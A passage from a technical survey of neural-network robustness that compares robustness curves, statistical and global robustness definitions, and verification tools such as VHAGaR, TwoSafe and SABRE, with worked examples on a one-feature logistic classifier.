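| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| KW | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| MMR-UNIV | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training gives the lowest error at 1/255, but at 8/255 it has the highest error of the four methods designed for robustness. The errors were measured using attacks, so the true values could be higher.

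The ranking of two networks by verified robustness can reverse in the same way. In the study of digit classes, the MNIST network called net had a robust accuracy of 94.8% at $\varepsilon = 0.012$, against 93.9% for relu_4_1024. At $\varepsilon = 0.04$, net had 40.4% and relu_4_1024 had 71.9%.

Risse and colleagues also prove that such reversals can follow any pattern. For any two lists of perturbation sizes with none in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower error at every size on the first list and the second has the lower error at every size on the second list. Testing a few more sizes therefore doesn't show which classifier has the lower error at the sizes in between. Of the 22 papers they checked from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported only one perturbation size.

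Testing at a single size also gives researchers an incentive to move radii just past that size. A robustness curve can reveal this but does not prevent it. For networks trained against perturbations of 0.1 on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, the curves changed slope at about 0.1, which Risse and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting to that size.

The mean radius reduces the curve to a single number without requiring a choice of $\varepsilon$. If misclassified inputs count as having radius zero, the mean is the area under the graph of robust accuracy:

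$$E[\rho] = \int_0^\infty P(\rho > \varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \int_0^\infty \mathrm{Acc}(f, \varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

The two integrands can differ only at isolated values of $\varepsilon$, which don't affect the area. The mean cannot show where two curves cross, and a few very robust inputs can offset many fragile ones in the average. For example, net_256x4 and relu_9_200 both have a mean critical epsilon of 0.067 on their correctly classified test images, but their lowest values are 0.011 and 0.003.

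### Counting harmful perturbations

All of these summaries treat an input as fragile if even one nearby input gets a different label. An alternative is to measure how common such neighbours are. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define robustness as the probability of a failure under a chosen distribution of inputs $p$:

$$P_{X \sim p}\big(s(X) \ge 0\big).$$

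To study one image, $p$ can be uniform over the ball around it. Then $s(X)$ is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the image's original class, so a value of zero or more means that another class scores at least as high as the original. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a similar measure, called adversarial density, and uses sampling to certify it at a stated level of confidence.

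Harmful perturbations can exist even when they are extremely rare. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and passes halfway between a 784-pixel image and the edge of an L2 ball around it. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside a smaller ball with $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.866$ times the radius, so it occupies at most $0.866^{784}$ of the original volume, which is less than $10^{-48}$. An attack that follows the gradient would find this region easily, but random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

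To estimate small probabilities, Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method draws random inputs and keeps those closest to failure, for example the closest 10%. It copies these inputs, moves the copies at random without letting them get further from failure than the level already reached, and again keeps the closest 10%. If one input in a billion fails, the method reaches failures in about nine rounds, whereas plain sampling would need about a billion inputs to find one. The method needs no Lipschitz constant and works with any network architecture. If it finds no failure before the estimated probability drops below a chosen minimum, it returns zero, which is statistical evidence of robustness but not a proof.

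Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to pairs of inputs. They argue that pointwise robustness is too strong in one respect, because it forbids failures that would almost never occur naturally, and too weak in another, because it guarantees nothing about other inputs. They draw both inputs from the data distribution and require

$$P_{x, x' \sim D}\big(\|F(x') - F(x)\| \le k\|x' - x\| \;\big|\; \|x' - x\| \le \delta\big) \ge 1 - \eta.$$

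Among pairs of inputs at most $\delta$ apart, the scores must change by at most $k$ times the distance between the inputs, except with probability at most $\eta$. The condition limits scores, not labels, so a pair on opposite sides of the decision boundary can satisfy it. It is hard to apply to photographs because two independently drawn photographs are almost never close together. Mangal and colleagues proposed an algorithm that first finds a region containing every violation and then samples within it, but they had not yet tested it on real networks.

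Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, average over both the data and the perturbations. Their measure, "tower robustness", is the probability of a correct label after drawing a random input and then a random neighbour $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$T(\varepsilon) = E_{(X,Y) \sim D}\Big[P\big(f(x') = Y \;\big|\; \|x' - X\| \le \varepsilon\big)\Big].$$

An input that is correctly classified and certified robust contributes 1 to this average, and any other input contributes at least 0. Certified robust accuracy is therefore a lower bound on tower robustness, though it can be much lower. If every input had a flat boundary halfway to the edge of its ball, as in the example above, robust accuracy would be 0 but tower robustness would be almost 1.

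Mu and Lim tested six training methods on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. The best network scored at least 90.6% on tower robustness, which measures performance under random noise. By comparison, Brau and colleagues give 74% as the state of the art on CIFAR-10 for robust accuracy, which measures performance against an adversary who needs only one harmful perturbation.

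### Averages called global

Risse and colleagues call their robustness curves global, Mangal and colleagues call their property "globally defined", and Mu and Lim offer "global" bounds on tower robustness. Webb and colleagues call their measure "intrinsic robustness" instead. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also checks sampled inputs, and accepts violations around each one if they are rare enough. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) builds its guarantee from checks at individual inputs.

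These measures cover more than one chosen input, but each depends on a probability distribution, so changing the distribution can change the result even if the classifier stays the same. In the one-feature example, the boundary is near 0.695. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the label is robust at every input if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, but at fewer than 3% of them if they are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8.

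Regions with zero probability under the distribution don't affect the average, but an attacker may be able to produce inputs from them, and a changed camera or a new group of users may do so by accident. Average sensitivity, a measure for functions of discrete symbols, also depends on a distribution, the uniform one. Global robustness doesn't depend on a distribution because it is a condition on all pairs of nearby inputs.

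### How many inputs are enough

The data distribution is usually unknown, so researchers estimate robust accuracy from a sample. If $n$ inputs are drawn independently and a share $p$ of them pass, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The interval is widest when half the inputs pass. In that case, it extends about 15 percentage points either way with 43 images, the number in Zhang's study of traffic signs, and about 10 points with 100 images. Narrowing it to one point either way takes about 9,600 inputs, nearly the whole MNIST test set of 10,000.

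Proofs for that many inputs take a lot of computing time. In Bosman and colleagues' experiments, one verification query on a small MNIST network took 0.29 hours on average. At that rate, measuring robust accuracy at a single perturbation size on 9,600 images would take about 2,800 hours on one processor core. Finding the critical epsilon took about 3.5 hours of processor time per image, so 9,600 images would take about 34,000 hours.

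Fewer images can be enough to compare two classifiers when both are tested on the same ones, because only the images where exactly one classifier passes affect the comparison. If there are six such images and the same classifier passes on all six, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%.

The formula breaks down when no input fails, because it then gives an interval of zero width. Mu and Lim use exact binomial probabilities instead, because approximations are unreliable for small samples and rare failures. If the true failure rate is $q$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ inputs is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For 1,000 inputs without a failure, that rate is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million inputs. The smallest radius in a sample isn't a reliable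 guide to the worst case either, because it can only fall as the sample grows, and for images the smallest radius over the whole space is always zero.

A larger test set also doesn't remove the variation between training runs. A confidence interval calculated from one trained network applies only to that network, so a claim about a training method requires results from several networks. With the standard deviation of 28.9 points that Le and Cao found, the average of ten networks would still have a standard error of about 9 points.

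## Robustness over the whole input space

The simplest global condition extends pointwise robustness from one input to all of them. A classifier $f$ satisfies it for perturbation size $\varepsilon$ if

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon.$$

This naive condition holds exactly when the classifier is pointwise robust at $\varepsilon$ at every input. *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (2018) defines global robustness this way and describes it as almost impossible, because most networks have adversarial examples. On a connected input space, no classifier that uses at least two labels can satisfy the condition for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, because it has inputs with arbitrarily small safe radii.

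### Why only a constant classifier satisfies it

The straight line between any two inputs $a$ and $b$ can be divided into steps of at most $\varepsilon$. If the condition holds, no step changes the label, so $a$ and $b$ have the same label. The classifier therefore gives every input the same label. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more steps but leads to the same conclusion. For two inputs 10 apart, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ takes 10,000 steps.

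The straight line has to stay inside the input space, as it does for images whose pixels range from 0 to 1. For connected spaces of other shapes, the result still holds because every non-constant classifier has some inputs with small safe radii.

Izza and Marques-Silva also searched for violations by computer. They ran a verifier on two copies of each network to find two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other that receive different labels. For three networks, it found such a pair in under a minute, even at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. For two convolutional networks, it reached the one-hour limit without an answer. The proof guarantees that violating pairs exist in any non-constant network of this kind, so the two timeouts show that the search was hard, not that the networks are robust.

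The argument is nearly the same for discrete inputs. For text under Hamming distance, the chain consists of single-token replacements, so every non-constant classifier fails the naive condition when $\varepsilon$ is at least 1. When $\varepsilon$ is below 1, every classifier satisfies the condition, because different texts differ in at least one token.

The chain breaks if the input space consists of pieces more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Categorical features, such as a person's type of employment, can create such gaps. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier verifiers that divide the input space by categorical features and compare only inputs in the same part. Within each part, however, the label must be constant, so the continuous features cannot affect it. This requirement rules out most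 classifiers of images or sensor readings.

### What the proof says about certificates

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that no non-constant classifier with real-valued inputs can be certified robust. They start from a published definition that calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the label stays constant in some set around that input. Their one-feature classifier has a decision boundary at about 0.6946, and every interval around that point contains inputs with both labels, so no such guarantee exists there. They extend the criticism to VNN-COMP, an annual verifier competition that tests robustness at sampled inputs, and call any result there that declares a network robust "necessarily incorrect".

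The proof is sound, but this conclusion follows only if a certificate is meant to cover every input. The one-feature classifier is robust at the input 0.4 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and a verifier can prove it. The proof shows that many certificates at single inputs do not establish that the network is robust, though it is easy to assume they do. In 2023, Izza and Marques-Silva described certification efforts as necessarily futile, but they softened this in the version published in 2025, writing that such efforts can be ineffective.

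A useful condition on the whole space therefore has to permit some label changes between nearby inputs. The proposals differ in which changes they permit. A small classifier from Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, makes the differences easy to calculate. Its input is a single real number $x$, its score for class A is $x$ and its score for class B is always 0. The label is A when $x \ge 0$ and B otherwise. The margin is $|x|$, and softmax turns it into a confidence of

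$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|x|}}.$$

This logistic classifier fails the naive condition because it gives different labels to 0.1 and −0.1, and to similar pairs much closer to zero.

### Limiting how much the scores change

The oldest alternative drops labels and compares scores. In their work on Reluplex, Katz and colleagues called a network globally robust if a small perturbation of any input changes each output by at most a fixed amount. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, state the condition for a chosen input region, which can be the entire space. If $\beta$ is the largest permitted change, the condition is

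$$|F_i(x) - F_i(x')| \le \beta \quad \text{for every class } i \text{ and all } x, x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Notation varies between papers. Katz and colleagues write $\delta$ for the distance and $\varepsilon$ for the change in score, while *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) swaps the two letters.

A non-constant classifier can satisfy this condition because small changes add up. Each step of the chain can move a score by up to $\beta$, so 10,000 steps can move it by up to 10,000$\beta$, which may be enough to change the label. If every score has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, the condition holds with $\beta = L\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$. But meeting the condition at a single $\varepsilon$ does not limit the slope. For example, $0.01 \sin(10^6 x)$ never changes by more than 0.02, but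 its slope reaches 10,000.

In the logistic example, the score for A changes by exactly the distance moved and the score for B never changes, so the condition holds at $\varepsilon = 1.5$ with $\beta = 1.5$. The inputs 0.1 and −0.1 still have different labels, although their scores for A differ by only 0.2. Katz and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the condition requires only that inputs on either side of a boundary have similar scores. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that such a condition does not test whether the label changes, which is what matters for a classifier. Izza and Marques-Silva make the same objection.

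The objection is fair for inputs near a boundary, but the condition does protect labels further away. Suppose the top class at $x$ leads every other class by more than $2\beta$. Within distance $\varepsilon$, its score can fall by at most $\beta$ and any other class's score can rise by at most $\beta$, so the top class does not change. The classifier is therefore pointwise robust at $\varepsilon$ wherever its margin exceeds $2\beta$. The value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without the margins, because both depend on the scale of the scores.

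The condition applies directly to networks whose outputs are quantities. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of an adaptive cruise control system, whose actions should not change drastically between similar situations. They apply the limit to one output at a time over a box-shaped input space.

### Abstaining between classes

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, keep the comparison of labels but let the classifier abstain. They add an output $\bot$, which means that the classifier declines to give a label. The condition becomes

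$$f(x) = f(x') \ \text{ or } \ f(x) = \bot \ \text{ or } \ f(x') = \bot \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon.$$

A chain from one class to another must now pass through an input where the classifier abstains. Inputs with different labels have to be more than $\varepsilon$ apart, so the abstentions between them must form a band too wide for a step of length $\varepsilon$ to cross.

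Any ordinary classifier can be converted into one that satisfies this condition, at least in principle. Leino and colleagues show that it is enough to return a label only at inputs where the classifier is pointwise robust at $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other received different labels under this rule. Their midpoint lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so the original classifier would have to give it both labels, which is impossible. (The midpoint must itself be a possible input, as it is for images with real-valued pixels.)

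For the logistic classifier and $\varepsilon = 1.5$, abstaining whenever $|x| \le 0.75$ is enough. Every input labelled A is then above 0.75 and every input labelled B is below −0.75, so any two inputs with different labels are more than 1.5 apart.

Under this condition, an attacker can still make the classifier abstain on a labelled input, for example by moving the input from 0.8 to 0.7, but no perturbation of size 1.5 or less turns an A into a B. Whether forced abstentions are harmless depends on what happens after them. A human reviewer may be able to handle a few unclear cases but not many.

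Izza and Marques-Silva note that this approach trains a classifier to flag inputs where it cannot guarantee robustness, instead of checking a finished classifier. This is true of Leino and colleagues' method, but the condition applies to any classifier with an abstention rule, however it was trained.

### Requiring robustness only at high confidence

Most classifiers already output a confidence score, which could indicate when to expect a stable label. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) applied this idea to rule-based security classifiers. One of its properties, called "high confidence", forbids a pair of inputs in which one reaches a chosen confidence threshold and the other scores below zero, on the opposite side of the decision boundary.

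Athavale and colleagues took up the idea for neural networks in 2024. For a confidence threshold $\tau$, they require that

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } \mathrm{conf}(x) > \tau.$$

The condition is called asymmetric because only one of the two inputs has to be confident. It is equivalent to pointwise robustness at $\varepsilon$ at every input whose confidence exceeds $\tau$. Once someone has proved it for a network, a user knows that a new input's label is stable if its confidence exceeds $\tau$, without running a verifier. A non-constant classifier can satisfy the condition if its confidence drops to $\tau$ or below before the chain gets within $\varepsilon$ of another class.

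With $\tau = 0.75$, the logistic classifier is confident when $|x|$ exceeds $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. The label changes at 0, so some confident inputs are only about 1.1 from an input with the other label. The condition therefore fails at $\varepsilon = 1.5$. For example, the input 1.1 gets label A with confidence just over 0.75, but the input −0.4, which is 1.5 away, gets label B with confidence 0.60.

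Athavale and colleagues argued in 2026 that this version is often too strict. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60%. If the surrounding system rejects every answer below 80%, nobody acts on the wrong label. They therefore proposed a symmetric condition, which applies only when both inputs are confident:

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon,\ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \tau \text{ and } \mathrm{conf}(x') > \tau.$$

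The logistic classifier satisfies this condition at $\tau = 0.75$ and $\varepsilon = 1.5$. Its two confident regions begin at $\ln 3$ and $-\ln 3$, so the gap between them is $2 \ln 3$, or about 2.2, which is too wide for a perturbation of size 1.5 to cross. The pair 1.1 and −0.4 no longer counts as a violation, because the confidence at −0.4 is below $\tau$.

Neither version guarantees that a classifier that is confident on an input stays confident when the input is perturbed. Even when the asymmetric condition holds, a perturbation can bring the top two classes almost to a tie without changing the label. A system that rejects low-confidence answers will then reject that input, just as a perturbation can make a classifier with an explicit abstention output abstain.

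Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also use an asymmetric condition, but they measure confidence by the margin between raw scores and set a separate threshold for each class. They look for the lowest threshold at which the condition holds, just as one can look for an input's safe radius instead of testing a single $\varepsilon$. For class A in the logistic example, that threshold is a margin of 1.5 when $\varepsilon$ is 1.5. Their definition also covers other perturbations, such as brightness changes, shifts of the image and a black square over part of it. It can also forbid only particular mistakes, for example allowing a perturbed image of a dog to be classified as a cat but not as a truck.

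With two classes, margin and softmax confidence determine each other, but with more classes, confidence also depends on the scores below the top two. In a ten-class network, a margin of 2 corresponds to a confidence of 0.88 if the eight lowest-scoring classes have negligible softmax weight, but only 0.45 if all nine classes below the top one are tied. A threshold on margin therefore selects different inputs from a threshold on confidence.

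### Which conditions imply which

For the same $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$, the naive condition implies the asymmetric one, which implies the symmetric one, because each successive condition constrains fewer pairs. Raising the threshold also removes pairs, so a classifier that satisfies the asymmetric condition at $\tau$ satisfies the symmetric condition at $\tau$ and at every higher threshold. The logistic classifier at $\tau = 0.75$ shows that the reverse implication fails.

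If the asymmetric condition holds at $\varepsilon/2$, the symmetric one also holds at $\varepsilon$ with the same threshold. Otherwise, two confident inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other would have different labels, and their midpoint, which is within $\varepsilon/2$ of each, would need both labels. The table gives the lowest thresholds at which the logistic classifier satisfies each condition. Its symmetric threshold at any $\varepsilon$ equals its asymmetric threshold at $\varepsilon/2$.

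| Perturbation size | Lowest symmetric threshold | Lowest asymmetric threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.622 |
| 1.5 | 0.679 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 0.818 | 0.953 |
| 6 | 0.953 | 0.998 |

In other classifiers the symmetric threshold can be lower than this pattern suggests. For example, a network might predict B with low confidence in a small patch and A with high confidence in the region around it. The patch violates the asymmetric condition even for fairly small $\varepsilon$, but has no effect on the symmetric condition.

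A classifier modified to abstain whenever its confidence is $\tau$ or lower satisfies the abstention condition exactly when the original classifier satisfies the symmetric condition. Leino and colleagues' definition is more general because it allows any rule for abstaining, including rules that ignore confidence.

A limit on score changes implies both confidence conditions once the threshold is high enough. A softmax confidence above $\tau$, for $\tau$ of at least 0.5, means that the leading class has a margin of more than $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$. If scores change by at most $\beta$ within $\varepsilon$, a margin above $2\beta$ keeps the label constant, so the asymmetric condition holds whenever

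$$\tau \ge \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta}}.$$

For $\beta = 0.5$ this gives a threshold of 0.73. The converse does not hold, since no condition on labels prevents a score from rising from 5 to 500 inside a region with a single label.

A threshold that is too low brings back the original impossibility. In a two-class network where ties go to A, every input labelled B has a confidence above 0.5. At $\tau = 0.5$, the asymmetric condition therefore requires every neighbour of an input labelled B to be labelled B too. Because the space is connected, repeating this step shows that if any input is labelled B, all of them are, so only a constant classifier satisfies the condition.

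### Empty guarantees and what to report with them

A useless classifier can satisfy any of these conditions. A constant classifier satisfies all of them, though its low accuracy makes it easy to detect. A classifier that always abstains meets the condition of Leino and colleagues, and one whose confidence never exceeds $\tau$ meets both confidence conditions.

The last case is easy to miss because the labels can still be accurate. Dividing or multiplying the logistic classifier's score for A by 10 would change its confidence but not its labels or safe radii. With a score of $x/10$ instead of $x$, only inputs above 11 or below −11 would reach a confidence of 0.75, so both confidence conditions would hold at $\varepsilon = 1.5$. With a score of $10x$, the confident regions would be only 0.22 apart and both conditions would fail.

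A global guarantee should therefore come with the share of test inputs it covers. Suppose inputs to the logistic classifier are spread evenly between −3 and 3. At $\varepsilon = 1.5$, 75% of inputs are above the lowest symmetric threshold and 50% are above the lowest asymmetric threshold. With the score $x/10$ and a threshold of 0.75, the guarantee covers no inputs.

The most informative single figure is the share of test inputs that are both covered and correct, because coverage alone doesn't show whether the covered labels are right. This share is a lower bound on robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ under the asymmetric condition, but not under the symmetric one, where a low-confidence input with a different label may lie nearby. For abstaining networks, Leino and colleagues report certified robust accuracy, which they call verified-robust accuracy. An abstention never counts as correct, so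 a network that always abstains scores zero.

These shares depend on the test set, even though the guarantee covers every input, including images of pure noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that excluding such images would require a formal description of meaningful inputs, which generally does not exist.

### Conditions on pairs of runs

A run of a network consists of one input and everything the network computes from it. A single run can refute some properties. For example, one input with confidence below 0.6 refutes the claim that a network's confidence is always above 0.6. A single run can also refute pointwise robustness at a chosen input $x$. The label of $x$ is known in advance, so one run on a nearby input with a different label is enough.

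No single run can show that a classifier violates global robustness. The logistic classifier outputs A with confidence 0.75 at 1.1 and B with confidence 0.60 at −0.4. Each answer is acceptable alone, but together they violate the asymmetric condition. Computer scientists call this a two-safety property, meaning that a pair of runs can demonstrate any violation. Two-safety properties belong to a wider family called hyperproperties, which relate several runs to each other. Other examples are a bound on the Lipschitz constant and the fairness requirement that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, receive the same label. Athavale and colleagues use one definition for both fairness and robustness, changing only the rule for which pairs to compare.

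Observing a network in use can reveal violations of global robustness but cannot show that none exist. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) proves that if a classifier is globally robust, every pair of inputs observed in operation satisfies the robustness condition. The converse is false. To show this, the proof takes a classifier with no observed violations and changes its outputs at two nearby inputs that have not yet occurred. The observations stay the same, but the changed classifier is not globally robust.

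A proof therefore has to reason about two unknown inputs at once. The standard way to do this, called self-composition, places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network:

$$(x, x') \mapsto (F(x), F(x')).$$

A condition on two runs of the original network is then an ordinary condition on one run of the doubled network, which existing verifiers can in principle check. For MNIST, the doubled network has 1,568 inputs instead of 784, and twice as many ReLUs. Katz and colleagues note that verification is also harder because far fewer ReLUs are fixed in advance when both inputs can be anywhere in the space. In a small ball around a known input, many ReLUs stay in the same state throughout, so the verifier doesn't need to split them into cases.

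## How global robustness is proved or built in

We can prove a global guarantee for a finished network, usually by reasoning about two copies of it, or build the guarantee into the network's design. If training keeps the Lipschitz constant small, the margin at an input can be enough to show that its label is stable.

### Searching over two copies

Athavale and colleagues took the direct approach in 2024. They gave the doubled network to Marabou, an existing verifier, and searched for pairs of inputs that violate the asymmetric condition. Marabou accepts only functions made of straight pieces, so they had to approximate the softmax. Their approximation uses the margin and ignores how the scores below the top two are spread. For $n$ classes, it can underestimate the confidence by up to

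$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2},$$

plus a small error from the straight pieces. This is 0 for two classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten, so the method suits networks with few classes.

They tested it on four small networks for tabular data, with at most 50 neurons each (15 ReLUs, by their later count). A credit-risk network passed at confidence thresholds above 0.75 and failed below 0.7. The other three passed at every threshold above 0.5. A pass at such a low threshold means little unless someone also checks that the network predicts more than one label, because a constant classifier would pass too.

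Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen turn the search into an optimisation problem. For a given class and perturbation, their tool VHAGaR looks for the input with the largest margin that the perturbation can still push into another class. Every input of that class with a larger margin is safe from that perturbation. The tool gives each ReLU a variable that is 1 when the ReLU passes its input on and 0 when it outputs zero. With 100 ReLUs, one copy of the network has up to $2^{100}$ combinations of these variables, and two copies have up to $2^{200}$.

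Many of those combinations are impossible because the two inputs are related. If the perturbation blackens one pixel, any ReLU that doesn't depend on that pixel is in the same state in both copies, so one variable can represent both. VHAGaR adds such constraints before the search begins. It also runs an attack that changes both the inputs and the perturbations, starting from many inputs with different margins. Each success raises the lower bound on the threshold, while the solver lowers the upper bound. A user can stop at any time and keep both bounds.

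Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested fully connected and convolutional classifiers of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. For a convolutional MNIST network with 540 neurons and a perturbation that blackens part of the image, the two bounds met within 72 seconds. Across their experiments, the gap between VHAGaR's bounds after three hours averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. In one test, VHAGaR found exactly how large the margin of a "2" must be to ensure that blackening a central square can't turn it into a "3". Sampling gave a figure only about a third as high, so anyone relying on it would have trusted labels that the perturbation can change.

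### Tracking the difference between the copies

TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids most of this case-by-case search by computing with zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own free number between −1 and 1. For example, the zonotope for a single pixel between 0 and 1 is $0.5 + 0.5e$, where $e$ is the free number.

A linear layer turns one zonotope into another exactly, and so does a ReLU whose input always has the same sign. If the sign can vary, the method encloses the ReLU's output in a band between two parallel lines and adds a free number for the position within the band. For an input $t$ between −1 and 1, the tightest band of this kind is

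$$\max(0, t) \in \{\,0.5t + 0.25 + 0.25c \;:\; -1 \le c \le 1\,\}.$$

With two copies, these bands lose too much information. Suppose the copies have inputs $t$ and $t'$ to this ReLU, at most 0.1 apart. Each copy's band has its own independent free number, so subtracting one band from the other only bounds the difference between the outputs by $0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55$. The actual difference is at most 0.1, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers.

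TwoSafe therefore passes three zonotopes through the network, one for each copy and one for the difference between them. At a linear layer, it multiplies the difference by the weights, and the biases cancel. At a ReLU, it bounds the new difference using the old one, so the difference in this example can stay within 0.1.

The starting zonotopes have to represent all pairs of inputs at most $\varepsilon$ apart. For an input number that ranges over an interval with centre $m$ and half-width $r$, TwoSafe uses

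$$x = m + \left(r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)e + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}a, \qquad x' = m + \left(r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)e + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}b.$$

The shared number $e$ moves both inputs together, while $a$ and $b$ each move one input. The inputs differ by $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(a - b)$, which never exceeds $\varepsilon$. Athavale and colleagues prove that this covers exactly the allowed pairs. Simpler versions don't work. If the copies share all their free numbers, both receive the same input and the perturbation disappears. If they share none, the same pixel can differ by 1 between the two copies instead of 0.1. Adding the whole perturbation to the second copy lets its pixel range from −0.1 to 1.1, which can produce counterexamples that are not valid images.

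At the output, TwoSafe considers every pair of different classes $j$ and $k$. It uses a linear program to ask whether the three zonotopes allow the first copy to choose $j$ and the second to choose $k$, each with a margin of at least

$$\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

Any confidence above $\tau$ requires at least this margin, which is about 4.6 for $\tau = 0.99$. For the asymmetric condition, the second copy needs no minimum margin. If no pair of classes has a solution, the network satisfies the condition. If a pair has a solution, it may exist only because the zonotopes are too large, so TwoSafe runs the network on the corresponding inputs to check whether they violate the condition.

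When the result is unclear, TwoSafe splits the problem in two by cutting the range of a free number $e$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the tool cuts $e$ at zero, one part covers pixels from 0 to 0.55 and the other covers pixels from 0.45 to 1. Because the parts overlap, every allowed pair falls entirely within at least one of them. Cutting a pixel's range at 0.5 and treating the halves separately would miss pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52.

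### What TwoSafe has proved

The largest network in the evaluation has 500 ReLUs, 561 inputs and six classes. It recognises activities such as walking and standing from sensor readings. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, and the proofs cover the whole input space. The table shows the results for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ with a two-hour limit.

| Confidence threshold | Asymmetric condition | Symmetric condition |
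|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample in 11.3 s |
| 0.7 | Out of memory | Timed out |
| 0.8 | Timed out | Timed out |
| 0.9 | Timed out | Proved in 10.8 s |
| 0.99 | Proved in 2.5 s | Proved in 7.2 s |

Any pair that violates the symmetric condition also violates the asymmetric one, so the counterexample at 0.6 refutes both. Neither condition has been proved or refuted at 0.7 or 0.8. For the smaller perturbation size of 0.001, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric condition at all five thresholds in under three seconds each. The 2024 tool ran out of memory in every test on this network.

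These fast proofs needed no splitting, perhaps partly because the network was trained with a penalty on the size of its weights, which earlier work had found helpful for verification. A collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs in six layers was much harder to verify. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the asymmetric proof took 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7, and the tool timed out at 0.6.

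The collision-avoidance guarantee is also limited to a box in which three of the five input variables vary by less than 0.08, so it excludes most of the input space. A quick search in this box found no input that reached the required confidence, so the guarantee may apply to no inputs at all. The search did find such inputs for the other networks, so their guarantees apply to some inputs, but it doesn't show what share of test inputs they cover.

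### Splitting on the sign of a difference

Fukuda and colleagues also track differences, but they verify a limit on score changes instead of a condition on labels. Their tool, SABRE, uses branch and bound like the single-input verifiers described earlier, splitting the problem when its approximate bounds are too loose. SABRE splits on which copy has the larger input to a ReLU, rather than on whether that input is positive.

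If the two copies' inputs differ by $d$, their outputs differ in the same direction by between 0 and $d$. The cases where the first copy's input is larger and where it is smaller form two triangles that meet at zero. A linear approximation that covers both triangles also includes space outside them, and treating each case separately removes that space. In a tiny example network, splitting on an ordinary ReLU left the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the sign of the difference narrowed it to between −0.067 and 0.15.

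The test networks ranged from 305 neurons for collision avoidance to 9,518 in a convolutional MNIST network, and included classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. The approximate method alone solved 115 of 817 problems, and SABRE solved another 204. On CIFAR-10, however, splitting on ordinary ReLUs solved more problems than SABRE, especially at the smallest perturbation size. SABRE is also incomplete, so some problems would remain unsolved even with unlimited time.

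Although SABRE handles larger networks, its proofs for image classifiers covered only a small box around a chosen image, not the whole input space. Both inputs had to lie in this box, where each pixel is at most 12/256 from its original value. A box this small makes the proof much easier. The guarantee covers all pairs in the box, so it is broader than robustness at the chosen image, but it doesn't extend to images outside the box.

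### A certificate from the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant makes it possible to certify labels without comparing two copies for each new guarantee. Suppose the vector of scores $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in L2 distance, and the classifier gives $x$ the label $j$. For any other class $i$, the lead of $j$ over $i$ is $F_j - F_i$, the inner product of $F$ with a vector that has 1 in position $j$ and −1 in position $i$. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$. If a perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by $\Delta F$, then

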